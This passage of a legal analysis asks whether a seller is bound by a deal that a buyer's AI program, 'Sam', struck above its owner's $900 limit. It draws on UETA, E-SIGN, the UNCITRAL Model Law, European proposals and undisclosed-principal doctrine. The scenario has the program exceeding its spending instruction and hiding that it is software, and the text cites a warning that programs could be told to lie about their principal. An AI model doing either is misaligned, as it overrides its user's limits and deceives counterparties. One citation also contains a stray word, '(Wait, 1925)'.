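Two later cases concerned software robots that collected information from websites. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio's robot searched Register.com's database every day for new owners of domain names, and Verio then tried to sell to them. Register.com's terms restricted that use but appeared only after each search, so Verio argued that it had never agreed to them. The appeals court upheld an injunction against Verio, reasoning that a company accepts the terms if it knows them and still returns daily for the data.

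A federal trial court in California reached a similar result in *Cairo v. CrossMedia* (2005). Cairo's robots copied store advertisements from CrossMedia's web pages, whose terms required lawsuits to be brought in Illinois. The court held Cairo to that clause because its robots had visited the pages repeatedly and Cairo knew the terms.

Both decisions prevent a company from arguing that only its robot visited the page. But the courts relied on what the companies themselves knew, so the decisions don't establish that a robot can commit its user to something the user knows nothing about. Dana did not know about the $1,150 price until the evening.

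### Whether Lee had to know about the software

Section 14 deals with the objection that no human intended the contract. Under section 14(1), two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. Section 14(2) applies when a program interacts with an individual, as in Lee's chat.

Under section 14(2), a contract may arise from such an interaction, "including" one in which the individual acts voluntarily and "knows or has reason to know" that the program will then finish the deal. The same words appear in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Sec. 14. Automated transaction* (2021). The "including" clause is hard to apply to Lee, who thought "Sam" was a person and so did not know that naming a price would cause a program to do anything.

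The provision arguably does not cover Lee. The only interaction the legislatures described involves someone who knows about the machine, and they could have ended the sentence before the word "including" if knowledge were irrelevant. The drafters also wrote that UETA's model is two willing parties who deal electronically, and a person who doesn't know that software is involved is a poor example of a party willing to deal with it.

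The argument that the provision covers Lee is stronger. The word "including" ordinarily introduces an example, and the official comment explains that this one was added to validate click-through agreements. The comment describes a woman who reaches a website, reads a notice limiting the use of its information, clicks "agree" and downloads the information. A click has no meaning by itself, so it becomes assent only because she knows what it will do. Someone who enters a site without agreeing to anything makes no contract. Lee stated a price in words, so Lee's assent does not depend on knowing what an action will do.

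The knowledge requirement also protects individuals from being bound by a careless click. Dana would be using it against the kind of person it protects. Section 6 supports the wider reading too, because it directs courts to interpret UETA so as to facilitate electronic transactions.

Even if a court held that section 14(2) did not cover Lee, there could still be a contract. The section describes one way a contract "may" be formed and does not rule out others. The court would return to the objective test, under which Lee's offer and the answer "Deal" look like an agreement.

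Lee's ignorance would matter more if the program had bargained Lee down to $300 and Dana were suing for the lens. Lee might then argue that a human seller should not have to honor a price extracted by undisclosed software. UETA has no rule on that complaint, which falls under the law of mistake and misrepresentation.

### The federal act and New York

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers contracts in interstate and foreign commerce. Under 15 U.S.C. § 7001(h), which Proskauer quotes, a court may not refuse to enforce such a contract solely because electronic agents helped to make it, as long as the agents' actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

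That condition leaves the main question open, because E-SIGN has no test for attribution. Under E-SIGN, a contract is not void merely because software made it, but the statute does not resolve Dana's argument that the program acted outside its instructions. The program still counts as an electronic agent even though Dana read the log that evening, because the definition refers to the absence of human review "at the time of the action or response".

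E-SIGN generally lets a state that has enacted UETA apply UETA instead, so the federal rule matters most in New York, which has its own Electronic Signatures and Records Act instead of UETA. That act does not expressly provide for electronic agents. Proskauer expects a New York court either to apply E-SIGN or to look to UETA and its comments for guidance. It cites a state appellate decision that treats E-SIGN's rule giving electronic contracts equal effect as part of New York law.

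Lee would have a somewhat harder time in New York. A comment on a statute that the state never adopted can persuade a judge but has no special authority. The court would have to decide under common law whether "Deal" was Dana's act, so the choice between the tool theory and the agency theory matters more in New York than in Arizona.

### Whether "Sam" can be Dana's signature

A contract can exist and still be unenforceable. Section 2-201 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the body of state law that governs sales of goods, generally requires a written record for a sale of $500 or more. The person resisting enforcement, or that person's authorized agent, must have signed the record. The lens costs $1,150, so Lee needs Dana's signature. Many purchases by consumer AI agents will cost less than $500, so the requirement won't apply to them.

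The chat can serve as the record. UETA applies to sales of goods, and sections 7(c) and 7(d) allow electronic records and signatures to replace paper ones. In the drafters' example, two emails that agree on 100 widgets for $1,000, each ending with the sender's initial, satisfy section 2-201. A similar pair without a quantity does not. Lee's chat includes a quantity, one lens, and a price.

The signature is less certain. UETA defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that a person executes or adopts with the intent to sign. A program is not a person under the act, so the signature has to be Dana's own. Dana didn't type "Sam", didn't choose the name and may never have seen it.

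Lee has several answers. In the drafters' example of the reordering computer, section 9 attributes both the order and the signature on it to the computer's owner, although no human signs anything. A paper on the IMF website lists automated processing by an electronic agent among the ways to create an electronic signature. An assumed name does not by itself invalidate a signature, since people have long been able to sign commercial documents under names other than their own. Lee could also argue, without relying on the name, that sending "Deal" through Dana's program was a "process" that Dana adopted by telling the program to buy.

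Dana would reply that the order in the drafters' example bears the owner's name or other identifying information, while "Sam" identifies nobody. Dana might add that an instruction to buy for at most $900 shows an intent to sign only for purchases up to that price. The limit would then matter to the signature question even if it played no part in attribution. The comment treats whether there is a signature as a question of fact, and a court could decide either way here.

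Under the exceptions in section 2-201, Lee would not need a signature if Dana had paid for the lens, had received and accepted it, or admitted in court that there was a contract. Nobody has paid or shipped anything, and Dana can admit that the messages exist while denying that they formed a contract. A user who objects before any money or goods change hands therefore has a defense that may not be available a few days later.

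### The error rule and the people it protects

Some commentators think UETA lets Dana cancel the deal. Stern and Greenwood read section 10(2) as permitting users to reverse a transaction if their AI agent gave them no means to prevent or correct an error. Their examples include a shopping program that orders 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly writes that individuals may avoid transactions their AI agents made if they had no opportunity to catch the mistake. Both note that a provider cannot remove this right by contract.

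The text suggests the opposite. Section 10(2) allows an individual to avoid the effect of an error "made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". It was written for a shopper who types the wrong quantity into a store's website. In its comment, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws limits the rule to human error. It justifies the rule on the ground that two people can usually correct a mistake before either acts on it, while a machine may process the order at once.

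The drafters also covered mistakes made by the program, which they called system errors. Section 10(1) applies to these if the parties had agreed on a security procedure that would have detected the error, and only the party who followed the procedure can benefit. In all other cases, the ordinary law of mistake applies. The following table applies section 10(2) to four errors.

| Error | Whose error it is | Does section 10(2) allow anyone to cancel? |
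|---|---|---|
| Dana orders 100 mugs instead of one on a store's website | Dana's, in dealing with the store's program | Yes, Dana, if the website gave no chance to correct it |
| Dana types a limit of $1,200 instead of $900 | Dana's, in dealing with Dana's own program | No |
| Dana's program ignores the $900 limit | The program's | No |
| Lee types $150 instead of $1,150, and Dana's program accepts at once | Lee's, in dealing with Dana's program | Yes, Lee, if the program gave no chance to correct it |

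One defense of the commentators' reading is that the AI agent belongs to the provider and is therefore "the electronic agent of another person" when Dana gives it instructions. But section 10 concerns errors in transmissions between the parties to a transaction, and the provider is not a party to the sale of the lens. Dana would also have to describe the program as the provider's tool under section 10 and Dana's tool under section 9.

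The other defense is that if the program's acts are Dana's acts, its errors should be Dana's errors too. Section 10 could then apply when an AI agent makes a mistake on a store's automated website, as in the example of the mugs. But the drafters limited the section to human error, which defeats this argument as well. Even if the argument succeeded, it would not help Dana against Lee, because Lee is not a program. Proskauer more cautiously suggests only that section 10 may be relevant when a program misunderstands a prompt or invents facts, depending on the safeguards the parties used.

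Lee's right to cancel, in the last row of the table, does not depend on knowing that "Sam" is software, but a seller who assumes that "Sam" is human may never learn that the right exists. To cancel, Lee must notify the other side promptly after discovering the error, return anything received and not have benefited from it. The drafters suggested a confirmation screen as a safeguard. In a chat, the equivalent would be the program asking, "Just to confirm, you'd take $150?"

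### The UNCITRAL Model Law

UETA's drafters could only speculate about software that acts unpredictably. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) had such software in mind when it adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for legislatures. A model law has no force until a state enacts it, so a lawyer outside the United States would need to check whether the local legislature has done so and which optional parts it included. More than 90 states had enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce by the time the new one was adopted.

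Article 7 is clearer on attribution than anything in UETA:

1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure applies. It may be part of the rules of a platform that both of them use.
2. Otherwise, an automated system's action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. Nobody can deny attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

Under the guide, when several people are involved, a court should attribute the action to whoever has the strongest link to it, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action itself, who benefited, what the contract was for and what is customary in the trade. Dana deployed the program, set its limit and stood to receive the lens. The provider controlled much of how the program worked but gained nothing obvious from this purchase. A court applying the article would almost certainly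 attribute "Deal" to Dana, and the price of $1,150 would not change that. If the marketplace's rules made account holders responsible for every message sent from their accounts, the court would not need these factors.

Article 7 identifies the person behind an action but does not decide what that person owes. The guide leaves the legal consequences to other law and preserves both agency law and any claim the user may have against the company that supplied the system. Still, article 7 would prevent Dana from arguing that an over-limit acceptance was never Dana's act, an argument UETA leaves open.

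Article 8 offers users some protection, but it is optional. Some of those who prepared the Model Law thought that existing rules on mistake were enough and that a special rule might interfere with them. Where a legislature adopts it, and unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the counterparty may not rely on an automated action if two conditions are both met:

- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
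- The counterparty knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

Dana has a fair argument that the program's action was unexpected. The guide describes an unexpected action as one that would have led the user to refuse the contract, or to accept it only on fundamentally different terms. But the test is objective, so if the provider had warned that the program sometimes exceeds spending limits, a court might decide that Dana could have expected this.

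Dana would very probably fail to show that Lee knew or should have known that the purchase would surprise Dana. Lee set the price, $1,150 was presumably not absurd for the lens, and Lee had never heard of Dana or the limit. Because nobody told Lee that the buyer was using a program, Lee also had no reason to wonder whether the program's user would be surprised. If the program had offered $115,000, Lee should have realized that something was wrong. In practice, article 8 protects users against obvious malfunctions much better than against moderate overspending.

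The Model Law has no disclosure rule of its own. The drafters considered one but decided against it, partly to avoid having one law of contract for humans and another for machines. The guide gives examples of what disclosure rules might require, including the identity of the party using the system and a notice that a person is interacting with software. Article 9 preserves any disclosure duties that exist elsewhere, along with the penalties for breaking them. Concealing the AI therefore does not prevent attribution under article 7.

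National laws treat unexpected statements by software differently. Kern reports in *From Code to Consent* that, under the prevailing view in Germany, AI is the user's tool, and the user is bound by statements that look to the other side like the user's own commitment. Legal writers there reason that putting the system into operation shows a general intention to contract. A United Arab Emirates statute gives legal capacity to technological means of trading but also makes the business owner accountable for what they do. Both systems hold the user responsible, at least where the user is a business. Kern adds that a party to a cross-border deal may sometimes rely on its own country's law to argue that it never agreed, so Dana's location could matter if Lee sold from abroad.

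### The European rules for consumers' assistants

The European Law Institute, a private body that drafts proposals for legislators, has moved toward protecting the consumer. Its *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision in the EU* (2022) attribute an automated decision to the operator and bar the operator from denying it solely because a machine made it. They also call for disclosing that a decision is automated, unless this is obvious or unnecessary.

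The European Law Institute's newer rules cover a consumer who uses what the institute calls a digital assistant to deal with a business. Members adopted them on 15 April 2025, according to *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). Like the UN text, the rules are a proposal and do not bind anyone by themselves. They would not apply to Lee, who is a private seller, but would be relevant if Dana had bought the lens from a camera shop.

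Article 22 would limit when the assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer. Marie Jull Sørensen, who helped lead the drafting, explained at the launch that the limit applies when an assistant departs from reasonable expectations. The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), which summarizes the launch, describes this as a safeguard against malfunction and overreach. A purchase $250 above a clear limit is a plausible case of overreach.

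The Model Law differs considerably. Its article 7 attributes an unexpected action to the user, and article 8 then allows an exception that depends partly on what the other side should have known. As Sørensen explains article 22, attribution itself is limited, and the limit depends on how the assistant behaved. That would put Dana in a stronger position, but a shop that had acted in good faith could lose the sale.

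Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised that concern at the same event, questioning whether the rules were fair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. She also doubted that the institute had really rejected agency theory, since it called assistants tools but gave them several features of agents. Article 22 supports her point because it frees users from acts that go too far, just as the law ordinarily frees people from the acts of a human agent who lacks authority. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission welcomed the added legal certainty but warned that some obligations might hold back innovation.

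The rules are also meant to prevent disputes like Dana's. Article 6 requires suppliers to let consumers confirm a purchase, object to it, or opt out entirely. The European Law Institute's earlier *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making* made disclosure of a digital assistant's use a separate principle from attribution. A camera shop that was told a buyer was using a digital assistant would at least know to ask whether the buyer had approved the price.

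## Establish what was hidden: the AI, the principal or both

Lee did not know that a program was writing the messages or that Dana was the real buyer. A counterparty can know either fact without the other. A shop might see a notice that it is chatting with an AI assistant without knowing whose assistant it is. Usman, who came to collect Matt Robb's keyboard, knew who the seller was but not that Meta's Muse had written the messages. The rules on undisclosed principals cover only cases where the counterparty doesn't know about the person behind the deal, and don't address whether it knew that software was involved.

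The table shows four ways the program could have presented itself to Lee. In each case it hides that it is software, and the price is within Dana's limit.

| How the program presents itself | What Lee does not know | Closest category in agency law | Who owes Lee the price if a human wrote the messages | Who owes it if a program wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It writes as Dana, from Dana's account | That a program is writing | None, because Lee takes the writer for Dana | Dana | Dana |
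| "Sam" says it is buying for Dana | That Sam is a program | Disclosed principal | Dana | Dana |
| "Sam" says it is buying for a client it does not name | That Sam is a program, and who the client is | Unidentified principal | Dana and Sam | Dana, if Lee can find out who the client is |
| "Sam" appears to buy for itself | That Sam is a program, and that Dana exists | Undisclosed principal | Dana and Sam | Dana, if a court accepts one of the arguments below |

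When the program writes as Dana, Lee has the right name for the other party and loses little by not knowing that a program wrote the messages. Lee would be in the same position if Dana had let a friend type them.

If "Sam" says it is buying for Dana, the contract is between Dana and Lee under section 6.01 of the Restatement, and the agent is not a party unless it agrees to be. Lee is therefore not counting on Sam to pay. But Lee loses one protection, because a human agent would have to compensate Lee if Dana had never authorized the purchase, and a program cannot.

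If "Sam" mentions a client without naming one, section 6.02 normally makes the agent a party too. In the English case *Teheran-Europe v Belton* (1968), for example, an English firm bought 12 air compressors for an Iranian company it described only as "our clients". Two of the three judges called the Iranian company undisclosed, but Dempster (2022), in *The Undisclosed Principal Doctrine*, agrees with the third that it was unnamed, since the seller knew a client existed. Such a seller can ask for a name or refuse to continue without one. If Lee continues anyway and "Sam" is software, Lee has nobody to sue until the marketplace or the provider reveals who Dana is.

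In the actual chat "Sam" appeared to buy for itself, and only that case resembles an undisclosed principal.

### The undisclosed principal doctrine

Suppose Sam is human, has Dana's permission to spend up to $900, and buys the lens from Lee for $850 without mentioning Dana. Under section 6.03, Dana, Sam and Lee are all parties to the contract unless its terms exclude Dana. Lee can demand the price from Sam, who appeared to be the buyer, or from Dana, whom Lee has never heard of. Dana can demand the lens from Lee.

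Section 6.03 requires actual authority, and apparent authority cannot replace it because Lee did not know there was a principal. Section 2.06 covers some deals made without actual authority. Under its first paragraph, as published by the American Law Institute, a hidden principal may be liable for an unauthorized deal if the principal learns what the agent is doing and does not take reasonable steps to warn people who might rely on the agent's actions. If Dana had watched the bidding pass $900 and then let Lee turn away another buyer, this rule could make Dana liable. The second paragraph limits when a hidden principal can rely on secret restrictions on the agent's authority.

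Since Sam and Dana both owe the price, Lee may want to sue both. Under section 6.09, a judgment against Sam does not release Dana. Lee can still pursue Dana if Sam fails to pay, and Dana's debt falls only by the amount Lee collects. Dempster explains that under English law, a counterparty who discovers the principal must instead choose between the principal and the agent.

The leading English statement of the doctrine is in *Siu Yin Kwan and Another v Eastern Insurance Co Ltd* (1994), an appeal from Hong Kong to the Privy Council in London. A typhoon capsized the *Barquentine Osprey* in Repulse Bay on 8 September 1983, and two of the crew died. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Siu Yin Kwan and another v. Eastern Insurance Co. Ltd* reports that their representatives won $242,000 in damages from the employer, Axelson, which owned the ship. But the liability insurance was in another company's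 name. The Privy Council held that the insurer was liable to Axelson all the same, as the undisclosed principal behind the policy. Lord Lloyd summarized the law in five points:

1. A hidden principal can sue and be sued on a contract that an agent made with actual authority.
2. The agent must have intended to act for the principal.
3. The agent can also sue and be sued.
4. The counterparty can use any defense against the principal that it has against the agent.
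5. The contract or the circumstances may exclude the principal by showing that the supposed agent is the only party on that side.

English courts have since applied these rules to ordinary business services. In one case, a mortgage lender complained that a valuer had overvalued a property, and the valuer replied that it had no contract with the lender. The court let the lender sue as the undisclosed principal of the firm that had ordered the valuation, according to Estates Gazette's *Secured Residential Funding plc v Nationwide Building Society*.

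### Why lawyers call the doctrine an anomaly

Under the objective test, people make a contract by appearing to agree with each other. Lee never appeared to agree to anything with Dana, who took no visible part in the chat. Dempster sees a conflict between this test and the rule that a contract an agent is authorized to make has the same effect as one the principal makes in person. Courts resolved the conflict by giving priority to agency law, though they could have held that only the agent and the counterparty had a contract.

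In *Playboy Club v Banca Nazionale del Lavoro* (2018), Lord Sumption wrote that the undisclosed principal doctrine "survives in the modern law on account of its antiquity rather than its coherence". A casino had an associated company ask a bank for a credit reference on a gambler, without revealing that the reference was for the casino. The reference proved worthless, and the casino sued the bank for negligence. The UK Supreme Court refused to extend the doctrine from contract to negligence, and the casino lost.

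Dempster examines and rejects four attempts to reconcile the doctrine with ordinary contract law. They come from Tan Cheng-Han, from Wolfram Müller-Freienfels, from Arthur Goodhart and Charles Hamson, and from Ania Lang. A court's choice among them could affect whether it would extend the doctrine to a program, as the last column suggests.

| Explanation | Dempster's objection | Would it cover a program? |
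|---|---|---|
| In ordinary commerce, a counterparty is implicitly willing to contract with whoever is behind the agent (Tan) | Willingness is not agreement, and Lee would have to believe both that Sam was acting alone and that Sam was acting for someone else | Probably, since a seller who does not care who pays may not care who types |
| The principal provides the payment that supports the contract (Müller-Freienfels) | The exchange of promises supports a contract, and payment comes later | Yes, since Dana would be paying either way |
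| The doctrine is an early form of assignment, in which one person transfers contract rights to another (Goodhart and Hamson) | Assignment takes a deliberate act and transfers rights but not debts, and the common law did not allow it until Parliament did in 1873 | No, since a program has no rights to transfer |
| The agent's duties to the principal, combined with the principal's payment, justify letting the principal step in (Lang) | Duties between agent and principal do not explain why the counterparty owes the principal anything | No, since a program owes no duties |

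Dempster concludes that the doctrine almost certainly grew out of merchants' customs, which English courts absorbed, most likely in the 17th and 18th centuries. In a typical early case, an owner sent goods to a distant selling agent, often with a fixed price. Because communication was slow, the owner controlled the sale mainly through the instructions sent with the goods. Dana had little more control over the program once it started than such an owner had over a sale, unless Dana watched the chat. Dempster thinks lawyers should simply accept the doctrine as an exception.

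Rasmusen (2001), in *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, defends the principal's liability on economic grounds. The principal chooses the agent and can supervise it, while the counterparty does not know there is an agent. The principal can therefore prevent the agent's mistakes more cheaply and should bear the resulting losses. Rasmusen argues that the agent is also liable because the counterparty decided to trust the agent. If agents could escape liability by naming a principal later, unreliable buyers would hire respectable-looking people to deal for them.

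Rasmusen gives an example of how the secrecy can still be costly. A trader with no assets orders, on credit, goods that cost the seller $90 to make. The goods have a 90 percent chance of reselling for $105 and a 10 percent chance of becoming worthless in a recession, in which case the trader will not pay. The seller charges $101, for an expected payment of $90.90.

Now suppose the trader is acting for a solvent principal whom the seller does not know about. The principal would have to pay $101 even in a recession for goods worth $94.50 on average, so it would not authorize the deal. If the seller knew about the principal, a price of $92 would leave both better off. They do not make that deal because the seller is charging for a risk of nonpayment that does not exist.

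### When a hidden principal cannot enforce the contract

Suppose Lee agrees to sell for $850, then gets a better offer and refuses to ship. Dana wants to enforce the contract. The exceptions to the doctrine determine whether Lee can refuse because the buyer turned out to be Dana.

A contract can exclude hidden principals by stating that only the named parties have rights or duties under it. English courts have sometimes inferred such an exclusion from a single word. Dempster cites cases in which describing the agent as the "owner" or "proprietor" of the property prevented the principal from suing. But naming only the agent is not necessarily enough. In a 2020 New York case, an agreement to sell a work of art on consignment listed Edelman as the sole consignor and did not mention Artemus, the company that owned the work. The court still let Artemus sue, the Commercial Division Blog reports.

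Lee could have written, "I'm selling only to you, not to anyone you're buying for." Rasmusen points out that a seller can propose such a term without revealing anything important. An agent who proposes one gives the seller reason to suspect that there is a principal.

A hidden principal also cannot take over a deal that was personal to the supposed agent. In an Iowa case described in Chest of Books' *Rights And Liabilities Of The Principal Where The Agency*, a lender agreed to lend money to an agent in return for the agent's own written promise to repay. The principal could not make the lender accept the principal's promise instead, because the lender had agreed to take a risk only on the agent.

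*Said v Butt* (1920) applied the exception to a theater seat. Said had quarreled with the theater's management, which twice refused to sell him a ticket for the first night of a play. He sent a friend to buy one without mentioning him, but the managing director, Butt, turned Said away at the door. Said sued Butt for causing the theater to break its contract. The judge held that there was no contract with Said, because a theater has special reasons to choose its first-night audience. *Principal & Third Party*, on legalguide.ie, states that the principle applies where the personal element is "strikingly present".

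In *Dyster v Randall* (1926), Dyster wanted building plots from developers who distrusted him. A friend agreed to buy the land in his own name without saying that he was acting for Dyster. The English court ordered the developers to complete the sale. It held that staying silent about the real buyer was not a misrepresentation, even though Dyster knew that the developers would have refused to sell to him.

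Although both sellers would have turned down the real buyer, the cases came out differently because the buyer's identity mattered more in the theater's contract than in the developers'. The theater would have had Said in its audience on an important night, while the developers were selling land for money and did not need the buyer to be any particular kind of person. Lee's sale of a used lens is much more like the land sale.

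American courts have paid more attention to what the agent said. In *Kelly Asphalt Block Co. v. Barber Asphalt Paving Co.* (1914), a paving company suspected that a competitor would refuse to quote it a price for asphalt blocks, so it had a man named Booth order them in his own name. The blocks were defective, but the seller kept the money and argued that it would never have sold to a competitor. Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, ruled for the buyer. The seller had intended to contract with Booth and had done so. Nobody had asked Booth whether he was acting for someone else, and he had not lied about it. The buyer's private suspicion that the seller might object did not undo the contract.

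Cardozo left open what would happen if an agent falsely denied having a principal. Under section 6.11(4) of the Restatement, the counterparty can now avoid the contract in that case if the agent or the principal had notice that the counterparty would not have dealt with the principal.

Suppose Lee refused to sell to Dana last month after an argument, and Dana's AI program, "Sam", now assures Lee that it is buying for itself. If a court treated the program like an agent, Lee could cancel. Lee could not cancel because of that assurance if Lee had never heard of Dana and would have sold to anyone. A false claim to be human is a different misstatement, which falls under the general law of misrepresentation.

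*Kaufmann v. Sydeman* (Wait, 1925) shows how hard it can be to prove that a seller would have refused. Kaufmann wanted cloth from dealers who told him they had promised to sell it only to someone else. He had a raincoat maker they knew order 10,000 yards, supposedly for the raincoat maker himself, with Kaufmann's father-in-law as the intermediate buyer. Part of the cloth was below standard, and the trial judge awarded damages of $710.45. Massachusetts's highest court ordered a new trial because the record did not show whether the dealers still cared who was buying when they took the order. If they no longer cared, the contract was valid despite their earlier refusal.

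Rasmusen gives a reason to treat some objections as stronger than others. A seller who hates the hidden buyer may suffer a real loss when that person gets the goods, but a seller who learns that the buyer is rich loses only the chance to charge more, and the sale still benefits both sides. Lee would therefore have a weak case for canceling after learning that Dana is a wealthy collector. Rasmusen doubts that the law can do much even for a seller who hates the buyer, because a human agent could buy the goods personally and resell them to the buyer. Dana could not get around the exception this way, because a program cannot own a lens.

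Dana cannot avoid paying by relying on Lee's right to object. In *Kayton v. Barnett*, an 1889 New York case, sellers said they would not sell to certain buyers. The buyers' agent, Bishop, then assured the sellers that he was buying for himself. The buyers received the property, paid $3,000 and refused to pay the rest, arguing that the sellers had never agreed to deal with them. Judge Follett rejected the argument. The buyers had directed every step Bishop took and kept what he bought, so they could not use their own deception to avoid paying the rest.

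### Who is bound when "Sam" is a program

In each of these cases, a human go-between could also owe money. Lee can pursue only Dana, because a program cannot be a party to anything. A court could hold that Dana made the contract directly, apply the undisclosed principal doctrine by analogy, or decide there was no contract.

#### Dana as the buyer, under another name

If the program is a tool, there was no agent, so Dana was not a hidden principal. Dana was the buyer, and "Sam" was only the name on the messages.

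Lee can have a contract even though nobody is called Sam. In *King's Norton Metal v Edridge, Merrett* (1897), a swindler ordered wire using the letterhead of a firm that did not exist. The English Court of Appeal held that the seller had made a contract with whoever wrote the letters, although the seller could have canceled it for fraud. Lee likewise meant to sell to whoever was writing as "Sam". Under the tool theory, that person was Dana, even though Dana typed none of the messages.

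Under this approach, Dana could enforce the contract as an ordinary buyer. Lee could not object merely because Dana had been a hidden principal, but could still rely on the general law of mistake and misrepresentation.

#### Dana as something like a hidden principal

Some judges may find it artificial to say that Dana wrote messages Dana had never seen. They could instead compare Dana to a hidden principal, because Dana authorized a purchase, stayed out of sight and was going to receive the lens. A common complaint about the hidden-principal doctrine is that it lets the counterparty sue a second person it never bargained for. That complaint would not apply here, because Lee expected one buyer and would get one.

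The comparison is weaker for the agent, who under the English rules must intend to act for the principal. *Gray v Smith* (2013), summarized in New Law Journal's *Agency* (2014), confirms that if the agent meant to act for his own profit, the principal can neither take over the contract nor be sued under it. Instead of testing for intention, a court could rely on the program's log, which would show that it was working on Dana's request. But that would change the rule, and *Playboy Club* suggests that English judges may not want to extend a doctrine they already consider anomalous.

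Cardozo reasoned in *Kelly Asphalt* that the paving contract was complete because Booth existed, the seller had meant to deal with him, and he was personally liable. None of that is true of "Sam", which is a further difficulty in applying the doctrine here. A court that applied it would keep the principal's liability but drop the agent's, which was part of the reason the paving contract was complete.

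#### No contract with anyone

Dana could go further and argue that nobody bought the lens, because Lee meant to sell to a person called Sam and no such person exists. Cardozo wrote that there is no contract when one of the supposed parties is missing.

The English cases on mistaken identity offer some support. In *Cundy v Lindsay* (1878), a swindler named Blenkarn ordered goods from Lindsay in letters signed to look like those of Blenkiron & Co., a respectable firm on the same street. The House of Lords held there was no contract, because Lindsay had meant to deal only with the real firm. In a passage McKendrick reproduces, one of the judges stressed that the entire dealing was on paper.

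The House of Lords followed *Cundy* in *Shogun Finance v Hudson* (2003). A man used Mr. Patel's stolen driving license to obtain a car on credit in Patel's name, then sold the car to Hudson. By three votes to two, the judges held that the finance company had made no contract with the impostor because the written agreement named Patel as the customer, so Hudson had to bear the loss.

Both swindlers impersonated someone real. Lindsay wanted to deal with Blenkiron, and the finance company had checked Patel's credit. Lee was not trying to reach any particular Sam and had checked nothing, so the imaginary firm in *King's Norton* is a closer comparison. English courts also presume that people dealing face to face mean to contract with the person in front of them, whatever name that person gives. It is less clear how this presumption applies to a live chat, because the parties reply to each other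 in real time but do so in writing, as in the *Shogun* agreement.

Lee might have a better argument if Sam's supposed identity had affected the bargain. Suppose "Sam" had claimed to be a former student of Lee's and got the lens at half price. Lee would then have meant to deal with a particular person, or at least a particular kind of person. Nothing like that happened. Lee advertised the lens to strangers and negotiated only the price.

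*Kayton* weakens the argument when Dana makes it, because Dana's own program created the confusion. It does not defeat the argument completely, because the buyers in that case had kept the goods, while Dana has received nothing.

An American court would most likely treat Dana as the direct buyer. That result fits the tool theory and the official comment to UETA, and it does not require the court to treat the AI as a legal agent. If the court instead compared Dana to a hidden principal, Dana would still have to pay at $850. At $1,150, that comparison would not be enough by itself to bind Dana, because section 6.03 requires actual authority and Dana's instruction set a limit of $900.

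### What Lee needed to know

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, explain the agency rules in terms of the information a counterparty needs. A seller must judge whether the buyer can pay. If the seller knows who the principal is, they can check the principal's finances and reputation. Otherwise the seller can check only the agent, and the law lets the seller hold the agent to the deal. This also encourages human agents to reveal their principals, because agents who do so usually avoid liability.

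Neither part of this system works when the agent is a program. Lee could learn nothing about "Sam" that would help predict payment, and the program had no money to lose by not mentioning Dana. Desai and Riedl observe that the standard computer science model of an agent leaves out whether outsiders know that a principal exists.

To solve this, they would use agency law to identify problems that engineers should fix, rather than apply it directly to software. They think online commerce has already dealt with many of these problems. A program that buys from a large store usually has to go through the store's own interface, which requires an account and a valid means of payment. The store then relies on the card company, so it does not need to investigate the buyer.

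This works less well when a program negotiates before any payment system is involved. In their earlier article, Riedl and Desai warned that a user could tell a program to conceal or lie about its principal at that stage, then back out if the deal turned out badly. They compare this to software that reserves restaurant tables for resale. If nobody buys the reservation and the table stays empty, the restaurant may have no one to charge. Lee's chat has the same problem because the program wrote "Deal" before anyone had entered a card number.

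How much this matters depends on the deal. If Lee ships only after receiving the money, Dana's finances hardly matter, and Lee's main risk is losing another buyer while waiting for payment. A seller who offers credit, or a landlord who will depend on a tenant for a year, has much more reason to ask who the other party is.

The argument from creditworthiness calls for disclosure of the principal, and also of the AI if the principal is not named. If "Sam" had named Dana, Lee could have checked Dana's record without knowing that a program was writing. But a seller who hears only "I'm buying this for a client" may go ahead because the seller expects Sam to owe the price if the client does not pay. That expectation is sensible for a human agent under section 6.02 but mistaken if Sam is software.

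## When the AI went beyond its instructions

Dana's most natural defense is that the program had no right to go above $900. If "Sam" were human, a court would assess Sam's authority by asking what Dana had told Sam, and then what Lee could reasonably have believed. Because Sam is software, the court can only apply these rules by analogy. *The Next AI Frontier* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) observed that courts had yet to apply them to autonomous AI, and the 2026 *Perplexity* ruling did not change that.

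If Dana wins the argument that the AI lacked authority, there is no sale, even at $900, because Lee never agreed to that price. Lee keeps the lens but loses the $1,150 sale, and is $150 worse off if the next buyer pays $1,000. If Dana loses the argument, Dana owes the $1,150, including the $250 above $900.

A human agent would often have to pay that excess. Section 8.09 of the Restatement requires agents to stay within their actual authority and follow lawful instructions. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who may spend up to $100 on overnight delivery but spends $150. If the extra spending is beyond the agent's authority, the agent owes the $50. A program has no money to cover Dana's $250, so the loss stays with Dana or Lee unless one of them can recover it from the provider.

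### What Dana authorized

Under section 2.02, an agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words designate or imply, plus acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives as the agent reasonably understands them. Lawyers use "express authority" for what the principal directed and "implied authority" for the additional necessary acts. In an example from H2O's chapter on the scope of agency, someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, even though nobody mentioned it.

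Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that an AI agent's express authority could come from a command, a setting or a permission toggle. Implied authority might come from a user's habit of letting the agent do something without stepping in. If Dana had let it exceed three earlier limits without objecting, that would suggest it had implied authority to go over $900.

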